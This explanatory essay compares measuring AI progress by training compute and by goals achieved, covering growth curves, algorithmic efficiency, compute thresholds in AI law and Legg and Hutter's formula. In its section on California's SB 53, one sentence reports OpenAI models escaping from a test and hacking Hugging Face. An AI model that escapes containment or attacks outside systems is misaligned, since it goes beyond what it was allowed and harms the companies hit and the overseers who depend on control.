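# Measuring intelligence by computing power or by goals achieved, and what each choice says about the pace of progress

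## The question and the two graphs

How fast machine intelligence appears to be growing depends on how researchers measure it. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so anyone who wants to graph it must first choose something to count, such as arithmetic operations, exam marks or the length of the jobs a machine can finish. Depending on that choice, the line can come out straight or curve steeply upward. The shape matters because people cite graphs of past progress both for and against the long-running argument that machines able to improve machines would set off ever faster improvement, an "intelligence explosion".

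Two of those graphs sum up the dispute, and the first plots computing power. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over and over until its output improves. The arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.) Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now works at Microsoft, concludes in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that "AI is not linear. It is exponential." By his figures, the largest training runs have grown since 2010 from about 10¹⁴ FLOP to more than 10²⁶, a factor of a trillion. He likens a FLOP to one press of the equals key on a calculator. If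 all eight billion people pressed the key once a second without a break, 10²⁶ presses would take them about 400 million years.

The second graph plots what AI models accomplish, as measured by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, like an exam. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each benchmark and somebody writes a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, so no single benchmark can track progress over a long period. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with a statistical model that combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

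Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports both quantities. The compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, and the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On a graph with ordinary axes, compute curves upward more and more steeply, while the ECI score since September 2024 follows a straight line. Someone looking at the first graph could say that intelligence is exploding, someone looking at the second could say that it is improving steadily, and both would have read their graph correctly. The ECI score rose more slowly before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI puts that earlier rise at only 6 points a year.

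### Three choices inside one graph

People notice the choice of vertical axis, which includes choosing between measures of accomplishment as well as between accomplishment and computing power. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares two graphs of accomplishment. The ECI rises in a shallow, nearly straight line. The time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes half the time, curves upward. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

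The horizontal axis gets less attention. It can carry dates, which show how fast things are improving, or resources, which show how much an improvement takes. Epoch AI's two rates are enough to show the difference. If this year's compute is 1 unit, it grows to 5, 25 and 125 units over the next three years, while the index gains 14 points each year. Progress looks steady when plotted against dates, but the curve flattens rapidly when plotted against compute, because the first 14 points require 4 extra units, the next 14 require 20 and the next 14 require 100.

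This calculation gives compute too little credit in one way, but too much in another because it ignores better algorithms, which also raised the scores. Some researchers therefore plot effective compute, which counts an algorithm that does the same job with a third of the arithmetic as a tripling of the hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending on chips and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the product is even more so.

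Each centimetre on an ordinary axis adds the same amount, while each centimetre on a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. A number's base-ten logarithm is how many tens are multiplied together to make it, which is 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has estimated for programming tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes, GPT-5 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, 12 hours.

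On a linear axis with one centimetre per hour, GPT-3.5 is less than a tenth of a millimetre above zero and GPT-4 less than a millimetre. Then o1 is at 7 millimetres, GPT-5 at 3 centimetres and Opus 4.6 at 12, so nearly all the progress seems to happen at the end. On a logarithmic axis with 3 centimetres for each tenfold increase, the same numbers rise in steps of 2.7, 3, 2 and 1.8 centimetres, with no sudden take-off. The last point is uncertain on either graph, because METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

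A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, but readers who miss the axis label will mistake it for much slower growth. Analysts can also take logarithms before drawing a graph. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting curves, and notes that an exponential curve through the logged values would be double-exponential in actual hours. "Progress is exponential" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says what is growing.

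### Four shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity adds equal amounts in equal times, and exponential when it multiplies by the same factor in equal times. The percentage growth rate stays constant in exponential growth and falls in linear growth. In hyperexponential (or superexponential) growth, the percentage rate rises. Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which the rate rises so fast that the mathematical curve becomes infinite at a finite time. The invented examples below all start from 10, with the growth over the previous year in brackets.

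| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 12 (20%) |
| 2 | 30 (50%) | 40 (100%) | 60 (200%) | 15 (25%) |
| 3 | 40 (33%) | 80 (100%) | 240 (300%) | 20 (33%) |
| 4 | 50 (25%) | 160 (100%) | 1,200 (400%) | 30 (50%) |
| 5 | 60 (20%) | 320 (100%) | 7,200 (500%) | 60 (100%) |
| 6 | 70 (17%) | 640 (100%) | 50,400 (600%) | infinite |

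The linear column adds 10 each year, and the exponential column doubles each year. The hyperexponential column multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, so it gets very large but is finite in every year. The hyperbolic column is 60 divided by (6 − t), where t is the year. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is proportional to its size, so its growth keeps speeding up and its value goes to infinity as t approaches 6.

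The hyperbolic column trails even the straight line through year 4 and only matches it in year 5, so a few early points are poor evidence about which curve one is on. This is also a problem with the real data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from linear to hyperbolic, to four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, the steeper one for reasoning models, but several accelerating curves fit about as well on any one measure, and the analysts say they cannot determine a precise growth rate.

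Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any hyperbolic growth curve into an S shape well before the date when it would reach infinity. They consider it unknown where the bend would come. They credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, in 1985.

One history can contain several of these shapes at once. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If resources grow tenfold a year, from 10 to 100 to 1,000, their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so intelligence grows linearly while resources grow exponentially. Altman adds that the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence is super-exponential, and gives this as a reason for investment to keep growing. He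 gives no figures for the growth in value. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded about how intelligence responds to resources. They think exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

### What the word means and what people count

Four quantities could go on the vertical axis. Computing power is the number of operations used to train or run a system. Goal-achievement is how well an agent achieves the goals set for it, averaged over many environments. Achievement per unit of resource is that success divided by the time, data, energy or compute used. Prediction error is how badly a language model guesses the next piece of a text it has not seen. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested prediction error as a possible shared benchmark for general intelligence in OpenAI's *Perplexity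 and Intelligence*.

Ordinary and scholarly usage give some guidance on which of these "intelligence" refers to. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter used the recurring features to write their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula.

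How far the collection supports them depends on how strictly one counts. Only about 30 of the 71 definitions explicitly mention goals, ends, adapting or adjusting. Including those based on learning or problem solving raises the share to about two thirds. The wider count is defensible because Legg and Hutter treat learning as implicit in their definition, since an agent that cannot learn will not succeed in many environments. AI researchers' definitions meet the strict count most often, at 12 of 18, compared with about a third of those from dictionaries and psychologists.

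None of the 71 definitions equates intelligence with an amount of calculation. The psychologist Hans Eysenck comes closest with "Intelligence A", the biological machinery of the brain, but he also defines an Intelligence B for behaviour in real life and a C for test performance. Elsewhere in the collection, resources appear as a limit to work within. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals, which is close to the third candidate. No definition mentions prediction, though R. W. Young's faculty for perceiving order where others had seen disorder could be read as implying it.

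Legg and Hutter chose which definitions of intelligence to collect, had already built their own formal theory, and grant that no definition is objectively the correct one. Their collection isn't an opinion poll, but it is fair evidence that people mostly use the word "intelligence" for something an agent does.

Counting FLOP can still be useful as a proxy, even if it doesn't define intelligence. A proxy is something convenient to count that we hope rises and falls with the thing itself. A thermometer is useful in this way, though nobody defines health as body temperature. European lawmakers openly chose compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the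 lawmakers wrote that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, that benchmarks should supplement it, and that any threshold should strongly predict what a model can do.

How well compute predicts the goals a system can achieve is a factual question, and it may predict them poorly. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he added that outsiders' guesses had generally been too high, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

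Compute figures are often estimates because laboratories tend to keep their compute secret. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that Epoch AI estimates missing figures from the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's benchmark performance. When an estimate is based on benchmark performance, a point on the first graph comes from the same kind of evidence as the second graph, so any agreement between the two is partly a result of the estimation method.

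Much of the disagreement over the two graphs comes from treating computing power sometimes as the definition of intelligence and sometimes as a proxy for it. If intelligence simply means computing power, it is growing exponentially, but we can't infer from that what machines will be able to do. If computing power is a proxy, anyone who uses it needs to explain how much capability a given increase produces. Suleyman moves from the definition to the proxy when he says that capabilities look "quite easy to predict" from the trend. Altman looks at much the same build-up of resources, converts it to intelligence using a logarithm, and gets a straight line.

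The dispute is clearer when everyone says "capability" instead of "intelligence". CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends the change, quoting the researcher Victoria Krakovna's point that people attach too many different things to "intelligence", including consciousness. But the second graph uses a proxy too. Lewis counts two steps between a score and the ability people care about, first from the score to whatever the test measured and then from that to the ability, and the size of the gap between two people can change at either step. Running speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better.

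## Computing power as the measure of intelligence

Long before people tested AI models with exams, they compared computers with brains by speed. The best-known comparisons come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Ray Kurzweil. Each estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second, plotted the falling price of computing on a logarithmic axis, and extended the line to predict when an affordable machine would match the brain's speed.

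### The charts of Moravec and Kurzweil

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec judged that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a speed he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. In his earlier book *Mind Children* (1988), he used a lower figure, 10¹³, and forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

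Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had settled on 10¹⁶, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He also forecast that a machine would pass for human in typed conversation by 2029, and that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

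Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2017 a $699 graphics card, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, passed 10¹³ operations per second, 13 years earlier than he had predicted. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reaches 10¹⁴ for $1,999. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. In 2020 the $699 RTX 3080 performed about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of the computing power he had expected, though counting lower-precision operations narrows the gap.

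Kurzweil's forecast was wrong partly because he expected the growth itself to speed up. He estimated that the computing a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by about 2000. This growth is hyperexponential, so it curves upward even on a logarithmic axis. The acceleration did not continue, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a recent growth figure of 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Anyone who read Kurzweil's chart as a measure of intelligence would have to conclude that the growth of intelligence slowed in the decades when AI began to work.

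Computers also reached the predicted power without becoming intelligent. In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 estimate for a human brain, and nobody had a program that made it think. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil would have been surprised that software was a separate problem, and Kurzweil wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Moravec later forecast robots with the minds of lizards by 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040. Abilities came in a different order, with programs that write essays and computer code arriving before any robot as nimble as a mouse. Moravec gave the best explanation in *Mind Children*, where he observed that adult reasoning is easier to give a computer than a one-year-old's perception and movement.

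Kurzweil's graph also doesn't match his own definition of intelligence as making the best use of limited resources to achieve goals. If an engineer rewrites a program to do the same job with a tenth of the computing, the new program is more intelligent by that definition. The graph would not show the improvement, because it plots only how many operations $1,000 will buy.

### Does more computation mean more intelligence?

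The argument for measuring intelligence by computing power is roughly that thinking is a kind of computation, and that more computation lets a system search more possibilities and learn from more experience. Operations can also be counted in the same unit for any machine, and in principle for a brain.

Philosophers dispute whether thinking is computation. Even if it is, computing power can be a poor measure of intelligence, just as word count is a poor measure of a novelist's skill although novels are made of words.

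A lot of evidence supports the claim about search and learning. IBM's Deep Blue was examining some 200 million positions per second when it beat the world chess champion in 1997. Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950, finds that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. But the claim is only that computation lets a system search and learn. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a year on a program that adds one to a number, subtracts one and starts again. The chips perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, at least thirty times as many as it took to train most of this year's Claude models, and the machine can do nothing new at the end.

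A defender of the measure could sensibly reply that only useful operations count, but the only way to find out which operations were useful is to look at what the system achieved.

The brain's computing power is hard to measure because nobody knows what to count as one operation. In a 2020 review, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. On a chart where the price of computing halves every 2.6 years, going from the bottom of that range to the top delays the date when computers reach the brain's level by about 35 years.

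Computing power is easier to measure in machines, but still not simple. Chips can work with coarse 8-bit numbers or finer 16-bit ones, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Nvidia's Rubin chips run the coarse operations 4.4 times as fast. It is also unclear which models' operations to include in the total. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT.

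Running the same program on a faster machine raises another difficulty. Moravec and Kurzweil plotted operations per second, while Suleyman's graph of training runs plots total operations. If a chess program moves to a computer that is ten times faster, its operations per second rise tenfold, but it needs the same number of operations for each move and plays the same moves sooner. In a game with a clock, it could use the extra time to look further ahead and would probably win more often. Whether the program has become more intelligent therefore depends on whether deadlines are part of the task.

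Measuring intelligence by the amount of computing machinery gives doubtful results for animals. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's and has about 257 billion neurons, compared with our 86 billion. Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex puts people ahead of elephants by about three to one, because nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mostly coordinates movement. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. We may underrate pilot whales because they are hard to test fairly, but people who are confident that humans are more intelligent are basing that on something other than neuron counts.

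### Effective compute

Compute is a much better guide when everything else stays the same. If a laboratory trains the same kind of model on the same kind of data and only makes the run bigger, performance usually improves in a regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws". But laboratories also change their methods. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, and most also count reductions that come from better data.

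Effective compute is meant to correct the measure by multiplying a training run's physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over an older method. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year and the largest training runs use four times as much physical compute, effective compute grows 6 × 4 = 24-fold. After two years at these rates, it has grown 576-fold, while physical compute has grown only 16-fold.

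However, effective compute can't be calculated from operations alone. Someone must first choose a test, because a new method's efficiency gain can differ from one test to another. Suppose a laboratory's old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60% on a reading test and its new method needs 10²³, a tenfold gain. On a coding test, the new method might need only 2 × 10²² FLOP to match the old method's score at 10²⁴, a fiftyfold gain. If the laboratory runs the new method with 10²⁴ FLOP, that run has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP judged by the reading test and 5 × 10²⁵ judged by the coding test.

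The calculation uses the test only to determine when two models have done equally well, so stretching or squeezing the marking scale doesn't change the result. Effective compute therefore avoids the problem of saying what a 10-point gain is worth, but it still depends on the test's choice of tasks. It measures performance rather than resources used, and expresses that performance as the resources an older method would have needed to match it.

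An invention's efficiency gain also depends on how much computing power is used in training. Since about 2018, most language models have used a design called the Transformer, which replaced an older one, the LSTM. In experiments that Epoch AI's essay describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude or more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some inventions may make small training runs worse and improve only large ones.

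This makes it difficult to separate the two factors in the multiplication. Byrnes points out that if researchers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing more, but kept training bigger models, the usual statistics would still show algorithms improving every year, because each bigger run would get more out of the same invention. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the factors in another way, by modelling investment in compute as contributing to algorithmic progress. If that is right, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold would also reduce the sixfold gain from algorithms.

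### How fast algorithms are improving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. They first built a common scale of ability from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the scores can be used to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. They built this scale, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, without using data on training compute, and added that data only afterwards to estimate the yearly reduction.

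*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives much higher figures. For each of many levels on a published index of AI ability, it finds the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average is about 60-fold a year and the median is 16-fold. The standard earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year, but it covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

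"Catch-up" progress of this kind measures how little compute followers need to reproduce something a leader has already done. Unlike the leader, followers know that it is possible, and they can train on the leader's output, as DistilBERT did. Effective compute at the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on how much compute old methods would need to match the newest model. Nobody has trained a model that large with old methods, so researchers extrapolate from small ones.

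Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the MIRI result was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them with much less. The MIRI author dropped both models and got an average of 44-fold and a median that was still 16-fold, and Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. He still thought the estimates were too high, for other reasons. The slopes at different levels vary wildly and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much, and developers have become better at tuning models to benchmarks. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer, which a tally of training compute leaves out. Shah agreed, though, that threefold was too low for catch-up.

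The MIRI author doesn't fully trust the 60-fold figure either, and expects an improvement of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It lists published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and attributes the spread partly to a shortage of data, since some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. One such line gave an improvement of 30,000-fold a year.

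The choice among these figures matters enormously once it is compounded. The table assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end for both Epoch AI and MIRI) | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 24-fold | about 14,000-fold |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 64-fold | about 260,000-fold |
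| 60-fold (MIRI, average) | 240-fold | about 14 million-fold |

Each row assumes a constant yearly factor, so each describes exponential growth. The estimates leave a lot of doubt about how fast effective compute is growing, and they can't show whether the factor itself is increasing, because they assume it is constant.

Byrnes thinks the whole discussion gives algorithms too much credit, though he says he has no experience training language models. He guesses that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than a tenfold improvement, or about 30% a year. His example is nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms,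 2.5-fold from using the hardware more fully, and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. But GPT-2 was tiny by present standards, so the comparison would miss any gains that appear only in large training runs.

He also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger network is so hard to coordinate that the share of time the chips do useful work falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company records that as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and someone multiplies it by the growth in chips, the product is too high.

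In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He and his colleague Sam McCandlish both said that most of that year's Claude models were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this count includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to most of the models.

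To say that one factor "dominated" a combined gain, we need a rule for dividing the gain between factors, and the natural rule is to compare logarithms. If algorithms give a sixfold gain and compute grows fourfold, algorithms account for 56% of the logarithm of the combined 24-fold gain. If compute only doubles, their share rises to 72%. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the share from algorithms at perhaps 60 to 80%, counting spending on data separately. Algorithms can therefore come to dominate because they are improving faster or because training runs are growing more slowly. Kaplan's figures suggest that slower growth is part of the explanation at Anthropic.

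Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms requires experiments that run on chips. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of that research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs that such a speed-up had already begun. A chart of operations per training run would not show it.

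### Why laws still count operations

Lawmakers have kept using compute despite all this, mainly because they need a number that is available before anyone has tested the model. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take. Governments can also hope to control computing power. Barnett (2025), also of MIRI, describes proposals for thresholds above which developers would have to report their training runs, submit to monitoring, or stop.

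The European Union's AI Act still sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a general-purpose model above it must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because compute is only a proxy for capability, the threshold creates a presumption, not a final classification. A company can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them a year later.

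California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning after the main training run. These developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that the law took effect this year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

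Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and with 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that, which is below even the European threshold. California's law partly allows for this by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this is already happening, since most of this year's Claude models would fall below California's threshold.

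In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, after its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to McCandlish in IT之家, the incident had fallen outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. A tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, so the threshold would soon need lowering again.

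A low threshold can also cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the threshold alone, because cheaper chips will bring 10²⁵ FLOP within reach of more companies each year. But according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover only developers that also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. That condition would protect most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that had learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

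California may move further from counting the operations in a single training run. On 16 November 2026 the state published a review that recommends mandatory safety standards, testing by licensed outside bodies and a power to halt dangerous models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force until legislators, who return on 7 December, act on them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, one of the recommendations would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would still count compute, but as a sign of how fast the next models might improve.

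## Achieving goals across many environments

The alternative to counting operations is to measure what a machine accomplishes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into an equation that gives any agent a single score. AI researchers still use the idea. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place future AI on a continuum of machine intelligence whose far end is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

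### The formula term by term

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

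In the formula, the agent is π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is μ, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

The theory uses rewards because many agents can't understand an explanation. Nobody can tell a dog what an experiment is about, but the dog will work it out if the right behaviour brings food. In a narrow sense, the agent in the theory always has the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible. Different environments reward different things, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

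Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would settle the ranking, but someone would have to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect on average in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

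The "wide range of environments" includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. An environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on an idealised computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion coin flips almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them.

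Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of program halves it. A 10-bit environment weighs 1/1,024 and an 11-bit environment 1/2,048. The whole formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The score Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, gives the same first four numbers and then 58. We consider people intelligent for answering 10, so the measure should, on average, reward agents that expect simple patterns.

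*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) gives a stronger reason for preferring some environments to others. Hibbard considers a finite collection of environments containing every machine of a given size that never returns to an earlier internal state. He proves that if each environment has the same weight, all agents get the same score. For every environment in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks, so an agent that learns from the past does no better than one that acts at random. A useful measure must therefore give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future.

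### A specialist and a generalist

The following example uses invented numbers to compare two agents in three environments. In the button game, an agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. On the slide, it can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb without reward and collect a larger one on the way down. The third environment is chess. One agent, the specialist, is a superb chess program that does almost nothing else. The other, the generalist, learns a little from experience in any environment.

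| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0156, or about 0.05. The generalist scores 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.0016, or about 0.18, more than three times as much. With equal weights the specialist would have scored higher, with an average reward of 0.40 against 0.33, so the generalist's lead depends on the weights as well as on its breadth.

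Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learning program, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the best record. They rank the simple program higher. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue's engineers would have had to reprogram it.

A real description of chess would take far more than six bits. If it took 200 bits, chess would have a weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and playing it perfectly would not noticeably change anyone's score.

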